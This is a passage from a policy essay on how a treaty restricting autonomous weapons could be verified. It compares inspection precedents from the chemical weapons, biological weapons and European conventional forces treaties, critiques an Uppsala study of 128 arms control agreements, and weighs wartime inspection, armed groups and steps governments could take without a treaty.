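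Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays anonymous accounts that American and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours of the talks revising the text and removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Austria complained publicly that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The removed requirement would have helped inspectors because reliability can be measured. An army could show how often its software picked the wrong object in 3,000 trials without revealing anything about a particular attack.

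Supporters of a treaty still thought the report was good enough to start from. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that the report understates the progress made but is a sufficient foundation. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts the governments willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft elements.

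The report's definition would be hard for inspectors to apply, though. It covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the new wording fits networks in which the combination changes from one attack to the next. Suppose one drone films a truck, a server classifies it and a second drone strikes it. An inspector would need to know which of the three must keep the record, and the server may be doing the same job for 50 other drones.

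Because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, it could also include a drone whose autonomous mode stays locked while a pilot chooses every target. But it probably leaves out software that only proposes targets to people. Inspectors using this definition could examine thousands of drones that pilots had flown properly, but would have no mandate to inspect targeting software such as Lavender or Maven.

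### Choices that a verified rule has to settle

If a treaty required a person to choose every ground target, its drafters would have to decide several things before one member accused another of letting drones choose targets.

Any inspection scheme would have to settle who inspects. Officers from the rival army know what to look for and have a strong reason to search thoroughly, but they will learn things that help them in battle. Staff of an international body are easier to trust with secrets, though they need money, training and visas from the host government. A country's own inspectors with security clearance can see everything, but an enemy will not believe their findings.

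A treaty would also have to specify what triggers an inspection. Random checks treat everyone alike, while accusations direct inspectors to suspicious cases but can also be used by an enemy for harassment. If an inquiry takes a team six weeks, ten teams can finish fewer than 90 a year, but an accuser could file 90 complaints in a morning. The treaty would therefore need a quota on accusations or a small panel to reject weak ones.

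Secrecy is another problem, because fresh video reveals where pilots work and how good their cameras are. The time and place of an explosion are much less sensitive, since the enemy usually knows them already. A treaty could therefore require armies to report times and places within days, even if the video stays secret for months, as Gubrud and Altmann propose. It could also let inspectors watch the video on the army's premises and take away only their conclusion.

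The hardest choices are who decides whether a state has broken the rules and what happens if it has. An accused state with a veto will block any finding against it. If a majority of states decides instead, the accused state's friends will vote in its favor regardless of the evidence. Having technical staff publish their factual findings before any government votes helps, because governments then have to explain a vote against those findings. Automatic consequences are more credible, but states will more readily accept an agreement that leaves the consequences to its members.

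### How three treaties made these choices

Earlier treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and conventional forces in Europe settled these matters very differently.

| | Chemical weapons (1993) | Biological weapons (1972) | Conventional forces in Europe (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | An international body, the OPCW | Nobody | Officers of the other members |
| What triggers it | A routine schedule, or a member's accusation | A complaint to the UN Security Council, which may investigate | Annual quotas, at short notice |
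| Protection of secrets | The host may cover equipment unrelated to the inquiry | Members choose what to report | Members share data with one another |
| Who judges | Member states, by vote | The Security Council, subject to vetoes | The members, by consensus |
| What can follow | Loss of rights, referral to the UN | Whatever the Council agrees on | Complaints, suspension, withdrawal |

The chemical weapons treaty is the strongest of the three. OPCW inspectors watched its members destroy every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. The treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused member may not refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request only if three quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours, so the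 inspection goes ahead if 11 members don't vote against it.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in nearly 30 years. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a request in return. The host can also delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors land. That may be too short to remove all detectable residue from a chemical plant, but a soldier can reinstall a drone's software in minutes. The lack of requests may mean that the threat of inspection deters cheating, but it is equally consistent with members being too timid to request one.

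The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, so it could neither expose a real violation nor dispel a doubtful accusation. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Moscow blamed on bad meat until 1992. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections, arguing that it would expose American secrets without catching violators. When Russia used the complaint procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running illegal laboratories, only China voted with it in the Security Council.

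The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Members exchanged lists of their equipment every year and visited one another's bases to count it, and they destroyed more than 50,000 pieces. Counting works because a tank falls under the limit regardless of who commands it. A similar treaty could limit the number of armed drones, but not how often their software picks a target.

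The system also failed as relations worsened. Russia exceeded the regional limits during its war in Chechnya in 1999, stopped taking part in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023. These inspections had stopped 14 years before Russia massed troops around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22.

### The Uppsala count of 128 agreements

To see how common inspections are, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight:

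- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access and can confirm what states declare.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves, and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** members can raise concerns, with no binding procedure.
- **No oversight** of any kind.

The last group was the largest, at nearly 40 per cent. By the same count, states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

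These numbers are weaker evidence than the study takes them to be. It came out of a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026. It counts each agreement once, so a pact between two neighbours counts as much as the chemical weapons treaty, which has 193 members. One of its headings also refers to 40 per cent of weapons, when the figure is 40 per cent of agreements. The oldest agreements date from a time when no government would have let foreign officers into its arsenals. The study also lists the SALT agreements of the 1970s as part of the new inspection system, although the two superpowers checked those by satellite and sent no inspectors.

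Governments have signed fewer arms treaties that provide for inspection. They may have lost interest in inspection, or they may have signed fewer arms treaties of any kind. The study does not give the total number of arms treaties, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Verification continues under existing agreements, where OPCW inspectors are still at work.

Wan and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the boom of the 1990s. In one passage they say that inspections require mutual trust, and in another that durable systems arose when adversaries feared cheating they had no other way to detect. The second seems closer to the truth, since states that trust each other have less need of inspectors. It is also more encouraging for inspecting autonomous weapons, because fear of cheating is common. The count shows that a treaty on autonomous weapons without inspectors would be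 quite ordinary, but it does not test whether inspected treaties were kept better than others.

### Inspecting in the middle of a war

Most of these inspection systems were built for peacetime, but a rule about who chooses targets matters mainly in war. Suppose a unit illegally lets its drones choose targets ten times a day. If the video stays secret for a year and examiners then need three months to review it, the unit will have made about 4,500 illegal attacks before the first finding. Cutting the whole process to three months would reduce that to about 900. Even the faster check would come too late to stop the next day's attacks. A delayed check can only deter governments that expect to survive the war and to need other countries afterwards.

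Inspectors may also be unable to reach the site of an attack. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but attacks continued. After sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the OPCW judged the town too dangerous to visit and relied on samples, medical evidence and interviews. A year later in Douma, gunfire aimed at an advance party delayed its team, which reached the site two weeks after the attack. The investigators still established a good deal, but chemical traces last for weeks, whereas the evidence of who chose a drone's target may exist only in a control console on the attacker's side of the front.

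Political opposition can end an investigation even when violence has not stopped it. A joint UN and OPCW team had a mandate to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and it blamed the government for several. Russia vetoed renewal of the mandate in November 2017. OPCW members then voted to create their own team, which no single country could veto. The CCW has no comparable team, and because it decides by consensus, an accused member could block the creation of one.

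The consequences were modest, even though the treaty had trained inspectors, laboratories and almost universal membership, and Syria was a fairly weak state. The new team found in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW. The United States had bombed Syrian bases after two of the attacks, the second time with Britain and France, but Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

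Powerful states have less to fear from enforcement. Russia and the United States can each veto any penalty in the Security Council. The International Criminal Court issued warrants in 2024 for four senior Russians over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, and none of them has stood trial. A case about autonomous weapons would be even harder, because prosecutors usually have to prove what a person intended, and the commander can reply that the software picked the target. A treaty could partly solve this problem by making it an offence to release the weapon without the required limits, whatever it hit.

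Allies are probably more realistic enforcers than courts. If a country depends on foreign ammunition, chips or air bases, its suppliers could cut it off within a week of a credible report, while a court may need ten years. But suppliers have to be willing to act, and they are often fighting the same enemy by proxy. Few would cut off an ally in danger because its drones had attacked enemy tanks without a pilot's approval, though they might if the drones had attacked a market.

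### Armed groups

Armed groups can't join the CCW or the chemical weapons treaty. The law of war, including the ban on attacking civilians, still binds them, but they file no declarations and host no inspectors. They can also get the technology. Islamic State dropped grenades from modified hobby drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and a computer able to run recognition software now costs about $100.

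Investigators can examine what an armed group did even if it hasn't signed a treaty. The joint team in Syria also concluded that Islamic State had used mustard gas in the town of Marea in 2015. The finding could support a prosecution, but it carried no penalty that would have affected the group.

Some armed groups accept inspection. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has persuaded dozens of them to sign pledges against anti-personnel mines and to allow visits to check that they comply. Groups that want international recognition, or that live among the people their mines would injure, have reason to sign. A pledge on autonomous drones could work the same way, but it would attract the groups that already care about their reputation.

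Rules are easier to enforce on states that supply armed groups than on the groups themselves. The December 2025 draft would have members refrain from transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. A stricter rule could ban giving any armed group a weapon that selects its own targets. Investigators could sometimes use serial numbers from wreckage to trace a weapon to its supplier. But when a group buys hobby drones and downloads the software, there is no supplier to inspect.

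### What governments could do without a treaty

National logs are the easiest place to start. The American Senate draft would already require the Pentagon to record how weapons select targets. Such records help military investigators and courts, and would be available if a later treaty gave someone else the right to see them. However, a government could lose its own logs, and others might suspect it did so deliberately. It could reduce that suspicion by depositing hash codes of the logs with a foreign or international body as it creates them, without committing to anything more.

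Incident reports could do more than the experts' draft provides for. Civil aviation has a good model, in which the country where an airliner crashes investigates, the countries that built, registered and operated it may send representatives, and a preliminary report is due within 30 days. Armies could agree to circulate a short notice whenever a weapon attacked something it should not have, so that others using similar software could check for the same fault. They would be most willing to do this for friendly fire, where hiding the cause endangers their own troops.

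Aviation also shows where the model fails. When Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, Iran led the investigation. In its final report, it blamed an air-defence operator's error, and Ukraine dismissed the report as an attempt to hide the real causes. The report may have been right about the operator, but a government investigating its own missile crew has no easy way to prove it.

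A group of willing states could also write a treaty outside the CCW. Wan and colleagues recommend the method that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The governments behind that ban agreed on a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no state had a veto, and included campaign groups. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which led the push for a protocol in Geneva, could begin the same way. Bruun and colleagues mention the UN General Assembly as another route, but note that most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, which was before the November conference.

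The cluster munitions treaty has no inspectors either. Members report on their own compliance and can ask one another for clarification, which puts the treaty no higher than the second level on the Uppsala scale. The process that produced it prevented any single state from vetoing it, but did not solve the problem of verification. The United States, Russia and China also stayed out, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without at least the United States and Russia.

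A treaty with fewer members could still develop a means of inspection, which the CCW has not done. Its members could fit recorders to their drones, let each other's officers try to fool the recorders during exercises, and publish the results. The United States or Russia would be much more willing to consider a recorder that Brazilian and Belgian engineers had spent five years trying and failing to defeat. Members that belong to NATO would need a clause on fighting alongside states outside the treaty, like the one in the cluster munitions treaty.

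Finally, an accused army could voluntarily show neutral experts the record of a disputed attack to prove its case. This would be valuable when the accusation is false. But if the army picks the records, they prove little about its general conduct. An army that broke the rule in one attack out of ten could easily find 20 clean ones to display. If outsiders picked the 20 at random, the chance that all were clean would be only 12 per cent. A voluntary scheme therefore needs, at a minimum, someone other than the army to choose the attacks.

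### The case for a rule that nobody can check

Many governments would settle for a norm without verification, and two earlier bans offer some support for that position. The 1925 ban on poison gas had no inspectors, and it mostly held between enemies that could retaliate. The CCW's 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people has no inspectors either. The United States cancelled one such weapon that year, and no army is known to have made them part of its normal arsenal.

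Like a contract term, a written rule works partly through the lawyers and engineers who have to apply it. A government that wants a weapon mode the rule forbids must also hide it from its own parliament. The rule must be clear to have these effects. "A person must select every target on the ground" could be clear enough, but an engineer seems unlikely to refuse an order because the human judgment was not "context-appropriate" enough.

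The ban on blinding lasers is a weak precedent in one respect, since an army that can shoot a soldier gains little by blinding him. Drones that keep working under jamming are worth far more. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning, because other governments relaxed once a treaty existed, and the Soviet Union cheated without competition. A state that gives up autonomous attack in reliance on an unverified promise should maintain its jammers, interceptors and intelligence service.

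Investigators can also be added after a norm is established. Since the 1980s, the UN secretary-general has had the power to send experts when a member reports the use of chemical or biological weapons, separately from either treaty's procedures. In August 2013 such a team was already in Damascus when rockets carrying sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta. The team reached the area five days later and confirmed within a month that sarin had been used, although it had no mandate to say who was responsible.

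The General Assembly could ask, by majority vote, for a similar list of experts on autonomous weapons, including people who can read a drone's memory. The experts would need permission to enter, but most attacks across a front line land on territory that the victim controls, so the victim can let them in. Ukraine would have had good reason to admit such a team to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Russia could not have stopped the team from examining the wreckage, though it could have withheld its own records.
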